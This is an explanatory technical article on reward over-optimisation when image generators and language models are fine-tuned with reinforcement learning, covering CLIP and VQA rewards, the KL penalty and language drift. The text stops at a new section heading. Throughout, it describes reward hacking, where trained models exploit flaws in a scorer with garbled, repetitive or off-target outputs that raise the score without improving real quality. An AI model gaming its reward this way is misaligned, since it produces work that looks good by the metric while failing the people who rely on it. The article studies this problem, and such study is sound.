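# Reward over-optimisation in autoregressive image generation: KL penalties, CLIP and VQA rewards, and language collapse

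## How token-based image generators are trained and scored, and what can go wrong

Like a language model, an autoregressive image generator produces a sequence of discrete tokens, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. A separate network then turns the sequence into pixels. Diffusion models, the other main family, start from random noise and refine the whole picture step by step. Because autoregressive image generators are so similar to language models, the same reinforcement learning works on both. The model generates an output, a second model scores it, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well. However, the score only approximates what people want, and text models trained this way have slid into repetition and broken grammar while their scores rose. Whether image generators fail in a similar way, and what that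 failure would look like in a model that outputs no words, depends on how these systems work.

### From pixels to tokens and back

A photograph of 384 × 384 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 442,368 numbers. That is an impractically long sequence for a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict one by one. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) described a workaround that later systems adopted, in which a small grid of entries from a learned codebook represents the image and the transformer predicts those entries.

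Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, built the LlamaGen family of generators on that design. An encoder network shrinks the image 16-fold in each direction, which leaves a 24 × 24 grid of short vectors, each standing for a patch of about 16 × 16 pixels. A quantiser replaces each vector with the index of the nearest of the 16,384 vectors in the codebook. This gives 24 × 24 = 576 whole numbers, called image tokens. Reading the grid row by row from the top left, known as raster order, turns the tokens into a sequence.

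An index into 16,384 entries takes 14 bits, so the whole picture is heavily compressed, to about a kilobyte, and the decoder that maps indices back to pixels can only approximate the original. Using more tokens improves the reconstruction. Sun and colleagues' tokeniser scored 2.19 with 256 tokens per image and 0.94 with 576 on a standard measure of the statistical distance between original and reconstructed images, where lower is better.

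The transformer learns to continue such sequences. During pretraining it receives tokenised images with their captions, and each update raises the probability of the token that really came next. The probability of a full image $q$ given a prompt $c$ is then a product of 576 next-token probabilities:

$$p(q \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{576} p(q_t \mid q_{<t}, c)$$

To make a new picture, the model takes the prompt and samples tokens one at a time in raster order, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, feeding each token back in before sampling the next. The decoder then converts the tokens into an image. The model therefore fixes the top of the picture before it generates anything below, and it never revises earlier tokens. Vertically adjacent patches are 24 places apart in the sequence, which matters when applying measures of repetition designed for text.

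*Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 384 × 384 images, 16-fold reduction and codebook of 16,384, but a single transformer handles both text and pictures, with a separate output layer for each. *SimpleAR* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) generates images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, using 4,096 tokens per image from a codebook of about 64,000.

### One score for a whole sequence

Pretraining teaches the model to imitate real images one token at a time. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe two drawbacks of this in *AR-GRPO*. Likelihood may not match what people see as quality, and errors can accumulate when the model generates an image because it has to continue its own tokens after training only on real ones. Reinforcement learning addresses both by having the model generate complete images and learn from their scores.

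In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the model, which gives each possible next token a probability. The model receives a single reward after the last token, because a score for one patch index would usually be meaningless. The same description applies to a language model, except that its tokens are word pieces rather than patch indices.

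The update rule also carries over from text to images. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained a translation model with one of its simplest forms, which subtracts a baseline from the reward and uses the difference to raise or lower the log-probability of every sampled token. The formula doesn't depend on what a token represents, and it needs only a number from the scorer, so any model that can grade a finished image will work. GRPO, the variant used in most of the image work from 2025, samples several outputs for one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

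Suppose a generator draws two pictures for "a red dog", and they score 0.8 and 0.4. Training compares each score with the average, 0.6, and makes all 576 tokens of the first picture more likely and all 576 of the second less likely, including tokens for grass and sky that had no bearing on the dog. Over many samples, these irrelevant changes should cancel out. But training reinforces any feature that reliably goes with a higher score, even if a person wouldn't call it an improvement. Training therefore often includes a penalty for straying from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning.

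### Scoring with CLIP and with questions

CLIP, the older of the two common kinds of scorer, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that each output one vector. Its developers trained the pair on 400 million images and captions from the web, pulling the vectors of true pairs together and pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. To score a picture against a prompt, one encodes both and takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric:

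$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}), 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ is the text vector and $\mathbf{v}$ is the image vector. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and found that most values lay between roughly 0 and 0.4. The factor of 2.5 therefore stretches the scores to between 0 and 1. For example, a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

The metric was designed to grade captions, and it did that well. On expert ratings of captions for Flickr photographs, its rank correlation with human judgement was 0.512, against 0.501 for the best earlier metric, which also used human-written captions for comparison. But those ratings date from 2013, years before CLIP existed, so none of the captions came from a system trained to score well on CLIP, and the metric could rank them well yet still be a poor training target.

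CLIP has a known weakness in judging how the words in a caption relate to each other. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, point out that its text encoder can act as a "bag of words", barely distinguishing a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. On Winoground, which tests whether a scorer can match two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order, CLIP got 7.8% of the cases fully right, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

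Lin and colleagues proposed scoring instead with a visual-question-answering (VQA) model, which generates an answer to a question about an image. Their method, VQAScore, turns the prompt into a question, such as 'Does this figure show "the moon is over the cow"?', and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score. Two pictures that would both get a "Yes" can therefore score differently, at 0.6 and 0.9 for example. This helps GRPO, because the reward provides no training signal when every output in a group has the same score. *ReasonGen-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to score each image 0 or 1, and had to discard every group whose scores were all 0 or all 1.

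Another version breaks the prompt up. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, split "a red dog and a yellow cat" into the questions "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?", and for each they compute

$$\frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}} + P_{\text{No}}}$$

The division removes the probability the model gives to other words. If the dog question yields 0.60 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", its score is 0.75, and if the cat question yields 0.10 and 0.70, its score is 0.125. The reward is their average, about 0.44. These questions check objects and their attributes but not how the objects relate, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues combined them with other scorers. The scorer *DEPICT* (October 2026) generates its own questions and answers them once from the image and once from the prompt, but it still includes VQAScore's original question and the probability of "Yes".

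### Two measures of change, and over-optimisation

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Suppose a codebook has only two entries. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be zero if the policy had not changed. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, so the direction matters. Divergence also adds up over a sequence, so an average of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5.76 nats over a 576-token image. A reported figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing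 whether it is per token or per image.

Policy entropy, $H = -\sum_x \pi(x) \ln \pi(x)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across outcomes, without a reference model. The even split has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, and the 0.9/0.1 split has 0.33. Entropy fell as divergence rose in this example, but divergence can also rise while entropy stays the same. If the reference model had preferred the first entry by 0.9 to 0.1 and training reversed the preference, entropy would stay at 0.33 while the divergence reached 1.76. Zhang and colleagues found their image generator prone both to vanishing entropy, where output becomes nearly deterministic, and to exploding entropy, where it approaches noise.

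CLIP-S and the VQA probability are proxy rewards, computable stand-ins for what people want. Over-optimisation begins where a higher proxy reward stops meaning better output. Neither score is enough to tell whether the output got worse, so a second judge is needed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the true reward must fall as the proxy rises, so a plateau does not count. The usual way to study the effect comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stands in for human judges, and a second reward model is trained to imitate it and serves as the proxy. The experimenters then train a policy on the proxy while recording both scores. The gold score first grows roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then peaks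 and declines.

Aouad and colleagues ask how much of that divergence is useful. In their model, the useful amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, so ten times the data adds about 2.3 nats. Their proxies were trained on preference comparisons between texts, whereas CLIP was trained to match web images to captions, so the figure does not transfer to image rewards. The pattern to look for is true quality that rises and then falls as divergence increases.

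### What "language collapse" can mean, and where damage could show

Researchers use "collapse" and related terms for several different failures. Lee and colleagues used "language drift" for a model's gradual departure from natural language under a task reward. In *Degeneration-free Policy Optimization* (2024), Jang, Kim and colleagues use "text degeneration" for cases where a language model no longer produces natural text after reinforcement learning. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) uses the share of repeated word sequences as a proxy for collapse. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), "mode collapse" means low entropy and lost variety, even though each output may look excellent by itself. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) concerns models whose reasoning shifts from Korean into English. In one run, the Korean share of the output fell to 23.4% in the variant that scored best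 on a general knowledge test. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) covers "model collapse", a separate problem in which models decay after training on other models' output.

Here, "language collapse" means drift so severe that the output becomes repetitive, ungrammatical or meaningless. For systems that connect text and images, the evidence has to come from three sources.

Captions and dialogue are the simplest case, because the output is text and its tokens are words. Lee and colleagues found that their translation agent repeated the same token when its message length was not limited, and *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) reports repeated words in captions from a model trained on CLIP-S alone. These systems score the text directly, but the score depends little on grammar.

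Some image generators write a text plan describing what the picture should contain before they produce the image tokens. Jiang and colleagues call this plan the "semantic-level chain of thought" and the image tokens that follow the "token-level" one. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the prompt, written reasoning and image form a single sequence. The reward model scores only the image, but training credits that score to every token before it, including the text. The plan could in principle become ungrammatical without lowering the reward, provided the image tokens that depend on it still came out well. Language could also degrade through shared weights, because updates meant to improve images also alter the layers that produce text. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on text-to-image data alone makes a model forget much of its initial language ability, though they infer this from a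 benchmark on which starting from a language model's weights made little difference.

Then there is the image-token sequence. LlamaGen writes no text at all. A separate, ready-made encoder reads the prompt, and every token the generator can emit is an index into the codebook. It has no grammar to lose. Any string of 576 valid indices decodes into some picture, whereas most random strings of words are not sentences. (Misspelt letters on a painted shop sign are a flaw in the picture, not in a language the model writes.)

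A token-based image generator can lose the regularities it learned in pretraining about which patches plausibly follow which. A stuttering sentence would correspond to the same few codebook entries repeating across regions that ought to differ, which would appear as a repeated texture or a duplicated object. Garbled syntax would correspond to neighbouring patches that do not fit together, which the decoder renders as smears, seams or broken shapes. A text model's reliance on one stock phrase would correspond to an image generator returning nearly the same picture for every sample of a prompt. Yuan and colleagues measured lower policy entropy and less varied images after reinforcement learning. Repetition within an image is the hardest of these failures to measure, because a clear sky may legitimately use a handful of codebook entries over hundreds of patches, so a good picture can have a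 rate of repetition that would mark a paragraph as broken.

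## 2019–2022: trained agents lose their English, and the KL penalty becomes the usual answer

Damage of this kind is easier to measure in text, because a human translation of the same sentence shows what normal output would look like. Lee and colleagues used this comparison in their 2019 experiment, which gave two translation models a joint task. A sender translates a French sentence into English, and a receiver translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, no matter how odd the English is.

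### The translation game

Lee and colleagues first trained the two models separately on translated TED talks, so the sender started out writing real English. They then trained the pair together on captions of about 30,000 photographs, which exist in all three languages. The sender's reward for a message was the log-probability that the receiver assigned to the correct German caption given that message. The receiver learned from the correct German by ordinary supervised training, so it could adapt to any change in the sender's messages. During this joint training, Lee and colleagues used the human English captions only to check how far the messages had moved from English.

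The reward did not encourage the sender to end a message, so Lee and colleagues cut each one off at the length of the French source. A fall in the English score therefore reflects the wording, not just excess length.

The plainest version of the experiment used only this reward and the simple update rule described earlier, which is called policy gradient. Other versions added one or both of two further terms to the reward. With both, it was

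$$R = \log p_{\text{receiver}}(\text{German} \mid \text{English}) + \beta_{LM} \log p_{LM}(\text{English}) + \beta_{G} \log p_{G}(\text{image} \mid \text{English})$$

The likelihood term, with weight $\beta_{LM}$, comes from a separate language model and is higher for messages that look like normal English. The grounding term, with weight $\beta_G$, comes from a model that matches captions to photographs, and it is higher when the message fits the photograph that the French caption describes.

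The BLEU scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. German BLEU measures success at the task, and a fall in English BLEU measures drift. The results for joint training are averages over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the TED talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only, sender frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
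| Policy gradient alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With likelihood (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With likelihood (image captions from MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With both (Wikipedia text) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| With both (image captions from MS COCO) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Policy gradient alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. Most of the German gain did not require any drift, since training only the receiver, with the sender frozen, raised the German score by 6 points. Every version with an added term also beat plain policy gradient on German, so better German did not require strange English.

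Grounding without the likelihood term recovered less than 2 of the 15 lost points of English. A score for how well a text matches an image evidently does little to keep the text grammatical, and a CLIP reward is the same type of score.

### Flat and repetitive, or fluent and vague

One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. After training with plain policy gradient, the sender translated it as "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The receiver still produced the German word for "man", although "man" was not in the message. In one run, the sender wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose human English version contains "child". In the examples that Lee and colleagues print, the receiver correctly translated "punk" as "Kind", the German word for "child". None of the training data used "punk" in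 that sense, so the meaning must have arisen during joint training.

Over the whole development set, training with plain policy gradient increased the number of different tokens from 2,867 to 3,197. The sender used the most frequent words much less, which flattened the distribution. Lee and colleagues suggest that these words may give the receiver little information about which sentence to produce. But the average number of different tokens within a single message fell from 12.0 to 9.2, because the sender repeated itself.

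The likelihood term had the opposite effect. The sender now used only 2,438 different tokens and overused the frequent ones, especially quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions. The message about the old man became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. This is close to English but leaves out the jacket's colour. When the grounding term was added, the message included "black" again.

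Lee and colleagues measured, by word class, how often the sender produced a word that appears in the human English version. With the likelihood term, the rate rose from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the" and "a", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns. Adding grounding raised it to 43% for nouns, and from 18% to 26% for verbs. The likelihood term mostly repaired grammar, while grounding helped with content. A language model can't detect that the sender is using "punk" to mean "child", because a sentence about a punk sitting on a rock is good English.

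### A remedy by repeated imitation

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, ran the same game with a different training rule. They passed an approximate gradient from the receiver's error back into the sender instead of scoring sampled messages. The English BLEU score still fell from 29.4 to 14.5 while the German score rose from 15.7 to 27.1, so the drift isn't specific to policy gradient. Because the tokens are word pieces, some words were themselves garbled. Where the human caption describes a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the sender's message began "a man thththththththdeacdeaacc".

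Lu and colleagues' remedy alternates between task training and imitation. They copy the current models, train the copies on the translation task for 4,000 steps, and collect the English that the copied sender then writes. The original sender learns to imitate this English for only 200 steps, and the loop repeats. The short imitation phase is meant to pick up the regular patterns in the copied sender's language and miss many of its oddities. English BLEU stayed at 29.4 and German reached 28.3. When they stopped the loop partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

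A simpler method, which mixed the task training with continued supervised training on the original human translations, came close, scoring 29.7 for English and 27.4 for German. Weighting the human translations more heavily raised English to 30.8 but cut German to 24.6. Neither method fully solved the problem for rare words. For example, the imitation loop's version of the climbing caption was "a man that the datawall of the datad".

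### Why the reward leaves the language free to change

In all these experiments, the task reward depends on the message only through what the receiver does with it. Two messages that lead to the same German translation earn the same reward, even if one is a sentence and the other a string of fragments. Grammar, word meaning and style can change without lowering the reward, as long as the receiver adapts to the changes.

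Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, reduced the problem to a game with two shapes, two messages and two buttons. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor presses a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. The expected reward is

$$\sum_{o,m,a} p(o)\, I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m)\, R(o,a)$$

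where $o$ is the shape, $m$ the message and $a$ the button, and $I$ and $E$ are the probabilities with which the instructor and executor act. The reward $R(o,a)$ does not contain $m$. The pair can earn the full reward by using both phrases normally, or by having both agents swap their meanings.

Jacob and colleagues gave each agent a single parameter, its probability of using the phrases normally. They proved that if the two probabilities add up to less than 1 at the start, training ends with the meanings swapped. For example, if an executor begins by obeying "push red" 60% of the time, which is better than chance, and its instructor uses the phrase correctly 30% of the time, the executor ends up always pressing the wrong button for the phrase. The proof covers only this very small model, in which the messages are fixed and only their meanings can change.

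English seems to be good enough for the task, even though the agents abandon it. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks it out. When a human speaker could choose the most telling of several ordinary captions, a human listener picked the right scene in 97% of the difficult cases and all of the easy ones. But the game's reward doesn't favour English over a private code, so a model can drift away from English during training.

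One way to remove that freedom is to freeze the language model. Lazaridou and colleagues sampled 20 captions from a frozen captioning model and trained only a separate component to choose among them. This protects the grammar but limits the speaker to captions the frozen model already produces. When they trained models directly on the reward, they penalised the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models, a method they credit to a 2017 paper by Havrylov and Titov.

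### The KL penalty and the policy it aims at

The penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a complete output for a given prompt, such as a caption or a string of 576 image tokens. The first term is the average reward. The second grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of movement.

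Without the KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-reward output, or the few that tie for it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. An image generator trained to that point would return the same picture every time a user sampled from a given prompt.

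With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Written out as sums over all possible outputs, the objective is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) - \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, one adds the term $\lambda\left(\sum_x \pi(x) - 1\right)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant to be found (a Lagrange multiplier). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ is zero:

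$$r(x) - \beta\left(\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\ln \pi(x)$ gives $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) + r(x)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials turns the constant into a scaling factor $1/Z$:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

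To confirm that this is the maximum, one can rearrange the objective, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does, into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

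In practice the most useful form of the result compares two outputs $a$ and $b$, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If one output's reward is higher than another's by β, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. If the gap is 10β, they rise by a factor of about 22,000.

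The formula is much older than its use with language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. According to the paper, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered the formula.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior (the belief before any evidence), the factor $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior (the updated belief). On this reading, training with a KL penalty approximates a posterior distribution rather than searching for a single best output. Training can fail because it falls short of that distribution, or because the reward is wrong and makes the distribution itself a bad target. A smaller β means trusting the reward more, but Korbak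 and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### One half rewards likely text, the other variety

The penalty is a sum of two parts. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)] + H(\pi)$$

The reference-likelihood term is high when the reference model assigns high probability to the policy's outputs. The entropy term $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many outputs.

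Lee and colleagues' likelihood condition added only a version of the reference-likelihood term to the reward, and this term alone does not prevent collapse. The objective becomes the average of $r(x) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, which is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the output that maximises this sum. The best policy is again deterministic, but its single output is now a compromise between high reward and likely text. This fits the narrow vocabulary and surplus of frequent words in their results.

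The match with a KL penalty is not exact. Lee and colleagues gave the sender an entropy bonus in every condition, including plain policy gradient, to encourage exploration, with a weight independent of $\beta_{LM}$. In a KL penalty, the entropy and likelihood terms have the same weight. The likelihood also came from a general language model rather than a frozen copy of the sender.

The choice of reference model may explain why the full KL penalty failed in Lu and colleagues' translation game, where both the English and the German scores were worse than with no penalty. Removing the entropy term made both scores better than with no penalty, though the English still drifted more than under their imitation loop. Lu and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the entropy term. However, their reference was a language model trained on English captions in general, with no access to the French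 sentence. A policy that stayed close to it would have to produce the full range of English captions regardless of the French sentence, which conflicts with translating. A frozen copy of the sender avoids this conflict because it gives high probability only to plausible translations of the given sentence.

The opposite case, entropy without likelihood, fails more visibly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from novels, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. With no penalty, every sample they show reads "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", regardless of the preceding passage. With an entropy bonus but no reference model, the samples differed from one another, but nothing tied them to English, and they were still gibberish, full of phrases such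 as "Love this ride instantly". Both models averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive.

### From melodies to language models

The KL penalty was used in neural sequence models before most of the work on language drift. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a network on 30,000 songs and then rewarded it for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating notes too often. They worried that hand-written rules only partly describe good music, so they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs.

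Training on the rules alone destroyed that knowledge. The pretrained network gave the resulting notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, which is roughly the chance of picking any one of the 38 possible actions at random. The versions that kept the pretrained network as a reference stayed closer to the song data, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the pretrained network.

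This study also compared the likelihood term alone with two methods that used the full KL penalty. Listeners rated the likelihood-only melodies significantly more pleasing than those of one method and not significantly different from those of the other. These ratings don't show that the entropy term is unnecessary. Training with the likelihood term alone yields a single best note at each step, but Jaques and colleagues generated melodies by sampling from the network's scores, which restored variety.

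Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach to conversation. It trained chatbots on recorded conversations and rewarded signs that the human partner was enjoying the exchange, such as positive sentiment and longer replies. The chatbots could not try new replies during training, so their estimates of the reward for unfamiliar replies were unreliable and often too high. The KL penalty kept them near replies that the pretrained model considered realistic.

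Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty with a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human comparisons, the combination now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They subtracted the penalty from the reward of each sampled output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Averaged over samples, the second part equals β times the KL divergence. They gave three reasons for including it. First, it acts as an entropy bonus. Second, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, since a reward model trained on the original model's text may misjudge very different text. Third, it was part of the task definition in the style tasks, because the human judges rated only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

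Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the policy had moved too far and lowering it when it had not moved far enough. Their targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of about 24 tokens.

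A programming error flipped the sign of the reward, which by itself would usually have produced incoherent text. But it also flipped the sign of the KL penalty in such a way that training still pulled the model towards natural language. The human judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the opening passage, though its text remained fluent. A KL penalty can preserve grammar under almost any reward, even one that favours the content judges rate lowest.

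In 2022 Korbak and colleagues wrote that the penalised objective had become a widely used way to fine-tune language models, but they thought few people understood the reason for the penalty. They attributed the method's success to the penalty rather than to maximising reward. They argued that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while related methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as the penalised objective.

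### How much protection a given β buys

A small example shows how quickly the protection can disappear. Suppose that a model has three possible outputs for a prompt. One is ordinary, one is slightly better, and one is garbled but happens to exploit a flaw in the scorer, so it earns the highest reward. The formula for the optimal policy gives these shares:

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.02 | Share at β = 0.01 |
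|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.30 | 84.5% | 39.2% | 0.3% |
| Better | 0.0999 | 0.35 | 15.5% | 53.0% | 4.3% |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.04% | 7.9% | 95.4% |

At β = 0.1, the garbled output has a weight of 0.0001 × exp(0.45/0.1), or about 0.009, compared with 18.08 for the ordinary output and 3.31 for the better one. Dividing 0.009 by the total of 21.39 gives the garbled output a probability of 0.04%. At β = 0.01, its exponent is 45 instead of 4.5, and it gets most of the probability.

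The garbled output overtakes the ordinary one when its reward lead exceeds β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities:

$$r_{\text{garbled}} - r_{\text{ordinary}} > \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{ordinary})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{garbled})}$$

The ratio is 9,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.1. At β = 0.1, the garbled output would need a reward lead of 0.91 to outweigh the penalty, but its lead is only 0.15. At β = 0.01, it needs a lead of only 0.091, so 0.15 is enough. The penalty protects the model only while the reward gap is less than about 9.1β.

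A strong penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces almost no garbled output, but its average reward rises only from the reference model's 0.305 to 0.308, and most of its outputs are still the ordinary one. At β = 0.02, the better output is the most common, but about one output in thirteen is garbled. At β = 0.01, the average reward reaches 0.445, so anyone watching only the reward would conclude that this was by far the best run.

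With the likelihood term alone, the switch would be more abrupt. All of the probability would go to the output with the highest sum of reward and weighted log-likelihood, which is the ordinary output at β = 0.1 and the garbled one at β = 0.01. The entropy term leaves some probability for the alternatives, but the garbled output is still the most likely one if the reward favours it strongly enough.

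*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that KL regularisation prevents collapse, because the optimal policy gives some probability to every output that the reference model could produce. This is true but a weak guarantee, since at β = 0.01 a user would see the ordinary output only about once in 380 samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more cautiously describes the penalty as opposing the pressure towards collapse and needing careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that if a network can't represent the optimal policy exactly, a small β can push it towards a few high-reward outputs, with less variety than the optimal policy would have.

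Training may also stop short of the optimum, which can help. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained policy and the theoretical best after two million samples, though longer training largely closed it. In the three-output example, the reference model produces the garbled output about once in 10,000 samples, so a short run might never sample it, and a low β can look safe for some time.

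The scale of the reward matters as much as β, because only their ratio enters the formula. A β from one experiment therefore means little in another that uses a different scorer. CLIP-S multiplies the cosine by 2.5. If the rewards in the example were cosines, switching to CLIP-S while leaving β at 0.025 would have the same effect as lowering β to 0.01. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, which makes β easier to interpret. They used a β of 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

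Because real outputs are long sequences, the penalty protects against some defects more than others. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so an output that is garbled throughout is extremely unlikely under the reference model, while one with a local defect is much less so. Suppose a smear covers ten of an image's 576 patches, and the reference model assigns each of those ten tokens a probability 100 times lower than that of a normal choice. The smear lowers the image's log-probability by 46 nats. At β = 0.01, the smeared image would need a reward 0.46 higher than a clean image's to offset the penalty, which is more than the whole usual range of CLIP cosines. At β = 0.001, it would need only 0.046. If all 576 tokens were that unlikely, the required lead at β = 0.001 would still be 2.65, which is more than any two cosines can differ by. So as β falls, the penalty stops preventing small artefacts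 long before it stops preventing noise.

Some degenerate outputs are likely under the reference model. In a second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, Jaques and colleagues found that their model could exploit the reward with strings such as "CCCCC…", a chain of carbon atoms. They had to add explicit penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains. Even then, the trained model favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms, partly because the pretrained network already assigned carbon a high probability. The same could happen with image tokens. If the reference model assigns a high probability to a patch of plain sky after other patches of plain sky, a policy that fills too much of the frame with sky incurs only a small KL penalty.

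## 2022–2024: captioning models trained on CLIP scores repeat words and lose grammar

In the translation game, the sender's English could drift because the receiver learned to follow it. The English of a captioning model trained on CLIP-S also breaks down, even though CLIP's weights stay fixed. A captioning model takes a photograph and writes a sentence about it, the reverse of what an image generator does. The image stays fixed while the policy varies the text, so these models show what a CLIP reward does to language. They provide little evidence about image tokens, because an image generator receives its prompt as input and cannot change it.

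### Training on CLIP-S alone

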